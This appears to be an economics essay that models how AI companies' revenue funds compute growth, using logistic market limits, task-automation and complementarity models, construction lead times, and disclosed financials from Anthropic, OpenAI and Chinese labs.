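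The best available record of an earlier technology's revenue shows a similar pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones plots the share of value added that went to information technology between 1985 and 2025. Computers spread into nearly every workplace over those forty years, yet the share stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5%. Jones argues that rapid price declines outweighed the growth in use. Dollar revenue could still rise, but only about as fast as the economy. The $3 trillion peak in the made-up example would be nearly 3% of today's world output, so the example reasonably represents AI that earns about the same share of output as computers did, though AI that could do whole jobs might earn far more.

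Falling prices can also produce a hump instead of an S-curve. If the market has no limit but the revenue yield falls at a steady rate of 0.10 a year, because competition cuts prices faster than chip costs fall, compute in the worked example grows 3.7-fold over nearly nine years. By then r has reached 0.42, revenue no longer covers replacement, and the loop shrinks. A loop can therefore meet the stall condition late as well as at the start.

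### Revenue that follows the tasks AI can do

The logistic curve treats AI as one product with a fixed set of buyers. A timeline model needs revenue to depend on what AI can do, and the automation function in GATE is a convenient way to do this. In GATE the share of tasks that AI can perform rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. Let C be effective compute (the amount behind the most capable system, for this purpose), C₀ the level at which new automation starts, and C₁ the level that full automation requires. Between the two levels,

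share of tasks automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × ln(C/C₀) / ln(C₁/C₀)

The 0.1 is GATE's estimate of the share of tasks that machines could already do at the start. By default, C₁ is 10^36.5 calculations, and the gap between C₀ and C₁ is 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to C₁. The gap is about 5.9 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in calculations between C₀ and C₁ automates a further 15% of tasks.

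GATE doesn't calculate AI revenue from this function. To use it in the revenue rule, a modeller has to add an assumption, and the simplest is that customers pay the same amount for each newly automated percentage point. Revenue is then proportional to ln(C/C₀). Its growth rate follows by differentiating:

growth rate of revenue = growth rate of C ÷ ln(C/C₀)

Suppose effective compute C grows about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.5 in natural-log terms. When C is 2.5 orders of magnitude above C₀, ln(C/C₀) is 5.76, and revenue is growing at a continuous rate of 1.5/5.76 = 0.26 a year. Because that rate falls as C rises, revenue grows 26% over the next twelve months, rather than the 30% that a constant rate would give.

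| Orders of magnitude above C₀ | Share of tasks automated | Revenue growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 130% |
| 1 | 25% | 65% |
| 2.5 | 48% | 26% |
| 5 | 86% | 13% |

Effective compute multiplies 4.5-fold every year, but revenue grows by the same number of dollars each year and stops growing when AI can do everything. The formula covers only the tasks above the initial 10%. If customers also paid AI companies for that initial 10%, growth at 2.5 orders of magnitude would be about 21%.

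This makes the loop weak almost from the beginning. The elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute is 1/ln(C/C₀), which drops below one once C passes 2.7 times C₀ and below 0.4 once C passes about 12 times C₀. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, the economic loops would have to supply 0.4 for growth to accelerate. If companies keep reinvesting the same share of revenue, spending growth has to fall towards revenue growth, and it keeps falling.

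Even so, full automation could still be near. If chips improve by 45% a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow at a continuous rate of about 1.47 a year with no growth in spending. At 1.5 a year, going from C₀ to full automation takes nine years. With better chips alone, it takes 37 years. In this version of the loop, the date depends much less on revenue growth than on whether a slowly growing budget can sustain the current pace of algorithmic research.

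GATE sets C₀ nearly five orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025, which would mean no AI revenue from new tasks for about seven years at 1.5 a year. AI companies already have substantial revenue, so a modeller who uses the function to model revenue should start it at a much lower C₀. GATE also assumes that the cost of running the systems rises steeply with the difficulty of the task. One digital worker, meaning enough AI to replace one person at a task, needs at least 10^15 calculations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. With GATE's starting chips and algorithms, that is about $30 of hardware for a task in the middle of the range and $1 million for the last one. Even if customers pay well for the last tasks, AI companies might have little left to reinvest after paying to run the systems.

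### When most of the value comes last

It is a strong assumption that every percentage point of automation earns the same revenue. Tasks are often complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Jones calls the scarce ones weak links. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of working parts, but the failure of a seal destroyed it. If AI writes software for free but people still have to decide what to build, test it on customers and sell it, those remaining tasks limit the software company's growth.

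*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much automating some tasks can raise total output. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would multiply by [1/(1 − x)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, while GATE's default is equivalent to a σ of about 0.61. The table applies the formula to both values.

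| Share of GDP automated | Output multiple, σ = 0.3 | Output multiple, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| One half | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 35 |
| 99% | 7.2 | about 1,200 |

In both columns, going from 90% to 99% automation adds more output than the first 90% does. With σ at 0.3, automating a third of the economy, which is equal to roughly half of what workers now earn, raises output by less than a fifth.

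AI companies would not even receive all of that, because complementarity also lowers the price of whatever becomes plentiful. Suppose AI doubles the output of tasks that account for a third of GDP, with σ at 0.3 and competitive prices. Total output rises by 14%, but what customers pay for those tasks falls from 33% of the original GDP to about 10%. The gain goes to the people who do the tasks that are still scarce. Jones sees the same mechanism in the computer industry's flat share. It also helps to explain why the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year while computers improved so much. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's comparison, in which a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

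Under the revenue rule, strong complementarity is close to the worst case. Revenue stays low until near the end, then grows very fast, and companies cannot borrow against that late revenue to fund earlier spending. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, incomes become infinite around 2060. In both versions, growth cannot explode until the last weak links are automated. These simulations reinvest a fixed share of the whole economy's output, a far more generous assumption than reinvesting a share of AI revenue.

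Other economists find that the value comes much sooner. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70%. When they added investor uncertainty, research benefits that companies can't capture, and workers who can't change jobs, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. They don't take the early numbers literally, and call the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

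The disagreement is partly about σ and partly about speed. GATE's value of σ is a midpoint between published estimates of 0.45 and 0.87 for whole economies, while Jones and Tonetti test values between 0.1 and 0.5. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier. But the most important difference for the revenue rule is who pays. GATE's planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho's early surge in growth happens in an economy that has made that investment, so it is weak evidence that AI would earn much at 30% automation if earlier AI sales had to pay for the chips.

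The middle of the S can also be steeper than the logistic curve allows, even without complementarity. Epoch AI points out that a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model that has also had twice the training. In a toy economy that puts all its output into chips that never wear out, each doubling of the chip stock raises the growth rate. In Epoch AI's illustration, the growth rate doubles each time. Epoch AI assumes stable prices and expects the effect to end eventually, because any piece of work requires a minimum amount of computation. The effect would make the climb faster and the bend at the top sharper.

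### Telling a pause from the final plateau

Forecasters can infer little about the plateau from revenue figures alone until growth has slowed a good deal. In the logistic example, revenue peaks at $3 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay for labour at around $50 trillion. Raising M so that revenue peaks at that level instead makes the market nearly seventeen times as large, but it changes compute in year 5 by only 6%. The halfway point to the plateau then comes after 20 years instead of 12. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the first five years of data could get almost any value for the plateau.

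Growth may start again after it stops. If compute has settled at $7 trillion and a new model then opens the larger market, the growth rate jumps from zero to 39% a year. Until that model arrives, the company's accounts look the same as they would if growth had stopped permanently. Jones and Tonetti find something similar for the whole economy. They compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need a person. If past patterns continue, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, capital's share of income goes to 100% in the first and to zero in the second.

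Pauses in revenue growth are likely if automation comes in bursts. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how AI takes over workflows, finds that the gains depend on how tasks are arranged as well as on how many of them AI can do, and predicts longer chains of tasks as AI becomes more reliable. An AI system that can do steps one, two and four of a job may earn little until it can also do step three, when a customer can hand over the whole sequence. In that case, revenue would be flat for a while and then jump. Long lead times can also flatten revenue, even if demand doesn't change.

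Complementarity alone need not make a plateau permanent. In the *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) model, poor substitution between tasks guarantees full automation in the long run from any starting point. This result doesn't establish when full automation would happen, and it depends on AI continuing to improve at the tasks it can't yet do profitably.

The release of a stronger model is a better test of whether a plateau will last than the revenue curve. If customers then pay more in total for the same dollar value of serving compute, limited capability was holding back demand, and the plateau is probably temporary. If a clearly better model only takes customers from the old one or forces its price down, demand is closer to saturated. As long as people earn trillions of dollars in wages for work that AI can't do, there is also a larger market beyond the plateau, though AI might never reach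 it.

Whether the loop can reach the next market depends on how much more compute the company can get with flat spending. At the $7 trillion plateau, it spends $1.75 trillion a year on replacement chips, and each year's chips do more calculations per dollar. If the next market needs a hundred times more effective compute, chips that improve by 45% a year would supply it in about 12 years with flat spending. If algorithms also kept tripling in efficiency each year, it would take about three years.

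## Adding delays between spending and revenue

The growth equation assumes that new chips start earning revenue as soon as the company pays for them. Real companies wait months or years for that revenue. The lead time is the time between a decision to invest and the first revenue from the resulting system. Under the revenue-reinvestment rule, even a one-year lead time greatly slows growth, because delayed revenue also delays reinvestment.

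### The stages between one dollar and the next

Getting the money can cause the first delay. A company that spends only what customers have paid already has the money, but borrowing takes longer. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-centre plan in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the plan, much of it in early 2026, so raising the money took some months.

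The company then orders chips and finds or builds somewhere to run them. It does both at once, so the slower one determines the delay. Chips take about half a year to arrive, while a large data centre and its power supply take one to three years. Installation adds a little more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into revenue in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

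Chips that serve an existing model can start earning revenue right away. Chips bought for training take longer, because the company first has to train the model, test it, build products around it and release it. Training runs for frontier models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs probably stop making economic sense.

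Customers then have to adopt a new model. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Sales probably could not grow that fast if most customers took years to adopt a new model. A bank or hospital that has to reorganise its work around AI may still take years.

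In the equation, these stages form two groups. Let B be the build delay, which covers raising money, ordering chips and building. Let U be the use delay, which covers training, release and adoption. Yearly revenue R depends on the compute that was in place U years ago, and new compute depends on the revenue of B years ago:

R(t) = r·K(t − U)

K'(t) = s·c·R(t − B) − d·K(t)

Putting the first line into the second gives

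K'(t) = s·c·r·K(t − T) − d·K(t), where T = B + U

The delay between spending and revenue affects growth only through its total length, T, so a month saved on permits helps growth as much as a month saved on training. Suppose a company needs three months to raise money and 18 to build. Chips used for serving then start earning revenue after 21 months. If training takes another six months, and release and adoption take three more, chips used for training start earning revenue after 30 months.

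### What a fixed delay does to growth

To see the effect of T alone, ignore wear and write a for s·c·r:

K'(t) = a·K(t − T)

Suppose K settles into steady growth, so that K(t) = exp(g·t). The left side is then g·exp(g·t) and the right side is a·exp(g·t)·exp(−g·T). Dividing both by exp(g·t) leaves

g = a·exp(−g·T)

The unknown g is on both sides of the equation, but a few rounds of trial and error on a calculator will find it. In this illustration, a is 1.10, so compute would triple every year without a delay.

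| Delay T | Growth rate g | Compute multiplies each year by | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| 2 years | 0.45 | 1.6 | 15.4 |
| 4 years | 0.31 | 1.4 | 22.0 |

Under a fixed trend, a one-year delay makes everything happen one year later, because spending follows its own path and the compute arrives late. Under the revenue rule, the delay also slows growth, because today's new chips are bought with the revenue of a smaller, earlier company. With a one-year delay and growth of 1.8 times a year, that earlier company had only 55% as much compute as today's, so g is 55% of its no-delay value of 1.10. The proportion stays at 55% because next year's purchases will depend on this year's company in the same way. Each tenfold increase in compute takes 1.7 years longer than it would with no delay, so the gap keeps widening.

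Delays slow fast-growing loops the most. To triple every year despite a two-year delay, a company has to pay for its growth from one ninth of the revenue it would have without the delay, so the revenue yield must be nine times as high. In the worked example with wear, this raises the yearly revenue required per dollar of compute from $2.25 to about $20. The slower loop, with a yield of $1.00, is affected less. Its growth falls from 42% a year to 26% with a one-year delay and 19% with a two-year delay. No delay can make it shrink, because revenue's ability to cover replacement still depends only on whether s·c·r exceeds d.

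Real delays vary from one purchase to another. If half the money in the table's example earns revenue after one year and half after three, compute grows by 61% a year, compared with 57% if all of it earns revenue after two. Growth is faster because revenue from the first half can be reinvested before the second half earns anything. Gradual adoption has a similar effect. If customers adopt gradually with an average lag of one year, and nothing else causes a delay, growth is 94% a year, compared with 83% if they all wait exactly a year. Using a single average delay therefore slightly underestimates growth, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about the average itself.

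### Lead times that grow with scale

A fixed T may be too optimistic for a timeline model, because larger projects take longer. The main published estimate is in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI essay that lists what a lab has to do to get more compute at each level of investment.

| What the lab has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
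|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

For the smallest investments in the table, a lab can reserve rented chips a few days ahead. The largest require building a factory, which has taken about two and a half years in the United States, and permits can add several more years. As investment grows ten-thousandfold, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase.

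Second and Ho apply this to OpenAI. They estimated that it had a little over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. After accounting for lengthening lead times, they expect it to do so around 2035.

The five-year difference is larger than the increase in lead time. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold steps, which should add only 1.8 years to the lead time of the last project. One calculation reproduces the five years by assuming that each 2.2-fold step takes its usual year plus all the lead time added since the start. The extra waits then sum to 4.9 years. This amounts to assuming that a company waits to see the results of one expansion before starting the next.

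Epoch AI justifies that assumption by pointing to risk. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, so a project a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Second and Ho expect investors to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time and to look at the returns before each new step.

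The table shows how much time this caution adds. Going from $300 million of compute to $300 billion in one project takes 4–5 years. Doing it in three tenfold steps, and waiting for each to finish, takes 1–2 years, then 2–3, then 4–5, or 7–10 in total. In return, an investor who is disappointed by the $30 billion step has lost about $33 billion rather than $300 billion, which seems a good trade for the investor despite the delay.

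Second and Ho give several reasons why the slowdown could be smaller. Better benchmarks might help investors predict what a system will earn before it is deployed. Builders can sometimes work much faster than the table suggests, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus in 122 days, and they can apply for permits before they have the funding. Robots might eventually speed up construction. The slowdown also applies to a lab's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share. Finally, Second and Ho write that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match the full year they use elsewhere. In the calculation above, eight months would give a delay of 3.2 years, and four months would give 1.6 years.

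### How the projection has fared

The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. By the same calculation, OpenAI's compute should have about doubled in the first year after the essay. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The record for power capacity at a single site has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

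OpenAI's plans are even further ahead. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a trillion dollars buys roughly 33 gigawatts. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would pass a trillion dollars' worth of capacity in early 2029, sooner than even the projection without delays. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's 2025 capacity was already worth about $57 billion, far more than the essay's trend would have given by then. OpenAI's forecast of its own growth is also weaker evidence than chips already running.

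The table of lead times has proved more accurate than the projection. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for construction. Builders also open large sites in phases, which brings in the first revenue sooner. Second and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to open in late 2029 or 2030, but its first phase will probably start running in January 2028.

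These figures count from the start of construction, but the lead time counts from the decision to build. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to completion. Connecting to the grid now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and one small transformer part takes three to five years to get. Large companies get round these delays by buying land long before they need it, generating their own power and paying in advance for places in the queue for equipment. This preparation starts the stages earlier, before anybody knows how much capacity customers will want, but doesn't shorten any of them.

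The labs' compute grew quickly despite the long lead times the table suggests, probably in large part because they rented capacity that other companies had already ordered. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A lab that takes over a finished data centre has almost no lead time, as in the first row of the table, however much it spends. But the industry as a whole still has to wait for each data centre to be built, and the labs can't keep avoiding that wait once they use most of the world's AI chips. The slowdown may therefore have been postponed rather than avoided.

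Investors also did not wait for returns. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The lenders who financed the chips did stage their money, in about 16 releases over a little more than a year, but Epoch AI explains that each release follows the delivery of equipment that the lenders could seize in a default. The lenders did not ask what the previous chips had earned, so this staging limits their losses without slowing the reinvestment loop.

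It is less clear how often projects run late. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy intelligence firm Currence that 30–50% of the large-scale capacity expected in 2026 will not open that year. Only 5 of the roughly 16 gigawatts were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues had already criticized a similar estimate from another firm, Sightline Climate. They argue that such counts include announcements by inexperienced developers with no permits, customers or equipment, and that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. Their own forecast of what the large cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, but their objection is a good one because a site without foundations a few months before its opening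 date would not have earned revenue that year.

Serious projects are also delayed. A developer in New Jersey planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts in four months and took ten or eleven. Oracle expected to hand over a campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that regulators have not approved. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* describes satellite evidence that major projects will be more than three months late, though the companies deny this.

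Slips of a few months affect a timeline model less than you might expect from the headlines. In the table's example, lengthening a two-year delay by three months lowers growth from 57% to 53% a year. A two-year slip like Oracle's would lower it to 37% if it happened everywhere.

### Ordering ahead on a forecast

A company can avoid much of the build delay by ordering before the revenue arrives. Suppose it expects revenue to grow at a rate f, places its orders B years ahead, and pays on delivery. Its purchases at time t are then

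s·c·R(t − B)·exp(f·B)

If the forecast is right, R(t − B)·exp(f·B) equals today's revenue, so the build delay drops out of the equation and only the use delay is left. In the table's example, with a build delay of 18 months and a use delay of six, compute would grow 2.1-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. The company has to forecast revenue only as far ahead as the build takes. It still pays for everything out of revenue, although a supplier or lender has to cover the cost of construction until delivery.

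The forecast is hard to get right. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that small changes in monthly or weekly growth compound into very different outcomes, and that the range one to two years ahead becomes "really, really wide". Sales that grow by 10% a month multiply 9.8-fold in two years, while sales that grow by 8% a month multiply 6.3-fold. A company that planned its capacity for 10% growth but got 8% would have over a third of that capacity idle after two years.

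Orders already placed make the error worse. Suppose a company has $10 billion of yearly revenue, expects sales to triple every year, and needs two years to build capacity. Sales only double each year, so after two years it has capacity for $90 billion of sales and customers for $40 billion. If it kept ordering through the first year in the hope that growth would recover, and then stopped, deliveries would continue for two more years. By the end of year three, it would have capacity for $270 billion of sales and customers for $80 billion. About 70% of the capacity would be idle, and filling it would take another year and nine months even if sales kept doubling every year.

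Idle chips lower the revenue yield in the growth equation. A company that would earn $1.00 per dollar of compute at full use now earns about $0.30, less than the $0.42 it needs to replace worn-out chips. Investment stops, and a forecaster could easily mistake the pause for the final plateau. Cutting prices might put the idle chips to use sooner, but each chip in use would earn less.

A large overshoot in compute requires ordering chips based on forecast revenue, because a company that waits for the revenue to arrive hardly overshoots at all. In the logistic example, revenue never exceeds $3 trillion a year, so at most $1.8 trillion a year goes on chips. That is enough to replace the wear on $7.2 trillion of compute, so compute can't go more than 3% above the $7 trillion plateau, however long the delay.

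Companies now commit to very large purchases well in advance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, takes that total from a Bloomberg count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that includes data centres, leases and energy. Companies sign early to secure suppliers' capacity before rivals do, according to 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. It adds that the contracts could become a crushing burden if demand falls short.

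So far, ordering too little compute has been a more visible mistake than ordering too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticised rivals for taking too much risk, but taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that Anthropic is the one likely to suffer for underestimating demand. Anthropic's lease on Colossus costs up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

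The Colossus lease also shows why one company's bad forecast need not leave chips idle. xAI had capacity it was willing to give up, and Anthropic needed it immediately. Idle capacity becomes an industry-wide problem only if most builders are too optimistic at once, which is quite possible when they all look at the same sales figures. Even then, some of the investment keeps its value. About 35% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years and could house later chips. The chips lose value even when unused, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply.

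## Setting the parameters from company figures

AI companies have now disclosed enough about their finances to replace most of the made-up values in the growth equation, g = s·c·r − d. Outsiders long had to rely on leaked projections for Anthropic's finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, provided a better source in October 2026, and a November amendment added third-quarter results. No company reports r, c, s or d directly, so a modeller has to derive them from revenue, compute costs and operating profit.

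### Revenue against the compute bill

The easiest ratio to get from a lab's accounts is revenue divided by compute cost, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ratio rose from a little under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute costs were $5.6 billion.

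Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending fell back to about 1.7 in the third quarter. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts the cost of compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. About $5 billion of that was for short-term compute, which costs far more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. If the premium was 50%, an illustrative figure, Anthropic would have paid $8.2 billion at its usual prices and the ratio would have stayed at about 2.1. Most of the fall may therefore reflect higher compute prices rather than lower revenue per chip.

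Under the revenue rule, a lab that rents its chips can raise its compute spending by at most its operating profit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, enough to pay for 17% more compute. At that rate, compute grows 17% a year if turning earnings into working chips takes a year, and 90% a year, with compounding, if it takes a quarter. Short-term contracts offer the faster turnaround, but their price helped turn the profit into a $567 million loss in the third quarter, leaving no profit to fund growth.

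For a few months, though, Anthropic's own budget nearly followed the revenue-reinvestment rule. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. (Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion.) But cloud companies had paid for most of the chips, so Anthropic still depended indirectly on outside finance.

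OpenAI's latest full accounts are for 2025. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, the audited statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI had not published these figures, but Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified his reporting. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute, so it earned about 80 cents for each dollar of compute spending, slightly more than the earlier revenue estimate implied.

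### Research, serving and gross margin

The next step is to split the compute bill between research and serving customers. Epoch AI has done this for Anthropic, using press reports, and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The table also includes OpenAI, based on its audited revenue and costs and the compute estimates.

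| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $8.3 billion | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Serving compute | $8.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and all other costs | $17.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
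| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.80 | $0.66 | $0.29 | $0.14 |
| Research share of compute | 51% | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| Revenue left after serving compute | 39% | 40% | 28% | 67% |

The two Chinese companies were much further from covering their costs with revenue. Z.ai spent nearly seven dollars on research compute for each dollar of revenue. Both companies had too few customers to cover the fixed cost of keeping up with the frontier, like the company below its start-up threshold in the earlier example. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

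The Anthropic column needs some caution because it rests on a leaked projection of a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the same year. Part of the gap is probably pay in shares, which companies often leave out of such projections.

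Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. The filing suggests this was too low, because all of Anthropic's compute, including research, cost 48% of revenue that quarter. Serving compute alone therefore can't have brought the margin below 52%. If research still took 60% of compute, as in 2025, serving compute cost about 19% of revenue, leaving 81%. PitchBook's estimate could still be right if Anthropic's cost of sales includes other large items, such as the cut that cloud companies take for reselling its models.

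Using gross margin as c would count the serving chips twice in the growth equation. Most of the serving cost is rent, which pays for chips that wear out, and d already covers that wear. If a modeller treats the lab and its cloud provider as one business that owns the chips, the running costs are salaries, electricity, marketing and so on. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $7.7 billion, or 45% of revenue. Electricity and other data-centre running costs take perhaps another 4%, which leaves c at about 0.51.

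Leaving out share-based pay gives a higher c. Such pay dilutes existing shareholders but uses no cash that could have bought chips. Mowshowitz quotes an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which implies other costs of about 31% of revenue and c of 0.65. OpenAI's c was below zero in 2025 because its costs other than compute exceeded its revenue. These figures for c already subtract researchers' salaries, so s is now only the share of the remaining money that buys compute.

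### Revenue per chip

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. In April 2025, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated AI revenue at about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent and found that this figure had been flat since ChatGPT came out.

OpenAI's year-end figures show the same pattern, with annualised revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in 2023, 2024 and 2025. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a gigawatt runs about 700,000 of them, and each brought in about $14,000 a year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so flat revenue per gigawatt means revenue per H100-equivalent probably fell a little.

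Anthropic's revenue per chip has risen sharply since the end of 2025. OpenAI's 2025 compute bill was about $14.5 billion per gigawatt of average capacity, or $21,000 per H100-equivalent. If Anthropic paid similar rents, its revenue per H100-equivalent rose from about $14,000 a year at the end of 2025 to $43,000 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $36,000 in the third. If newer chips have made an H100-equivalent 30% cheaper to rent, the 2026 figures are $30,000 and $25,000. Depending on the rent assumed, revenue per chip about doubled or tripled within half a year, after hardly changing for three years.

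Better models are one likely reason, since customers pay more for AI that can finish a day's work without help. But Anthropic was also short of compute, and a company short of compute can temporarily raise revenue per chip by turning away its least profitable use or moving chips from research to serving customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth slowed just as Anthropic was paying high prices for extra chips. The second-quarter figure could therefore be a peak caused partly by scarcity, so projecting it forward is risky.

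Anthropic gets most of its revenue from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so falling token prices matter a good deal to it. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies sell AI output.) *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year. But the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models. A chip therefore has to produce about 20% more tokens each year to keep its revenue constant. If a company kept selling the same level of capability, the chip would have to produce nearly three and a half times as many tokens as the year before.

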